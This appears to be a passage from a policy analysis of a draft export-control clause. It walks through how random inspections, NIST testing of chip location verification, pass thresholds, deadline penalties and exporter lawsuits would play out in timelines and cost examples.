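> (a) Beginning 90 days after enactment, an exporter shall inspect a random sample of each foreign customer's covered chips at least twice a year, without notice. (b) Within 210 days after enactment, and once a year after that, the Director of NIST shall test location verification in the countries that receive the most covered chips and publish a finding for each model of chip. The Director does not need the Secretary's approval. Exporters shall provide the records the Director requests. (c) A method passes if the tests show, with 95 per cent confidence, that it wrongly flags fewer than 5 per cent of honest sites and detects at least 90 per cent of staged diversions. (d) Beginning 150 days after a method passes for a model of chip, exporters shall use a passing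 method on that model and may reduce the inspections in (a) to one a year. The Secretary may not require a method that has not passed, under this Act or any other law. (e) If the Director misses a deadline in (b), exporters shall inspect four times a year until the Director publishes the finding. (f) An exporter may sue to enforce this section, and section 1762 does not bar the suit.

Suppose this became law on 1 January 2027 and the first finding came 386 days late. Inspections would start on 1 April 2027. NIST would miss its 30 July deadline, so exporters would have to inspect twice as often from then on. The finding would arrive on 19 August 2028, and if a method passed, exporters would have to use it from 16 January 2029. Location checks would start about a year later than under the June text, but inspectors would have been checking chips for 21 months by then.

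The delay would also hurt the companies best placed to end it. In the earlier example, a small chip maker spent $6 million a year on inspections, so doubling them would cost it about another $6 million a year. That cost would give the company a reason to hand over records quickly. Because it is a concrete harm, it would probably also give the company standing to sue NIST for being late. Under the June text, a late study has no natural plaintiff.

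This is rather unfair to an exporter that has cooperated fully. Congress could exempt such companies from the extra inspections, but those companies would then have less reason to sue. The better compromise may be to limit the extra inspections to countries with a high risk of diversion.

If NIST reports on time and pings fail at 12 of 181 honest sites (6.6 per cent), the method doesn't pass. Exporters keep inspecting, the Secretary can't require pings, and NIST tests again the following year. The method wouldn't pass with seven failures either, because the clause puts the burden of proof on the technology. Since inspections continue either way, wrongly rejecting the method would do less harm than it would under a law with no interim duty.

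If the Secretary required pings anyway, a company would have an express right to sue under (f). Even without (f), (d) is a specific prohibition of the kind the D.C. Circuit looks for. But (d) might be too strict. If BIS learned that one customer in Malaysia was probably a smuggler, it couldn't make pings a condition of that customer's licence. An exception for individual licences would solve this, but BIS licenses most of these exports one at a time, so a Secretary could add the same condition to every licence. Limiting the exception to customers about whom BIS has written evidence would leave a smaller loophole.

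The clause protects less well against a dishonest or careless finding. NIST could choose well-connected sites in Singapore and stage diversions that are easy to spot. Publishing the test data would help, as would a nonbinding GAO review. The clause also needs funding, because tests in several countries would cost far more than interviews. If Congress passed it without funding the tests, NIST would miss the deadline, and exporters would carry out four inspections a year until the study was funded.
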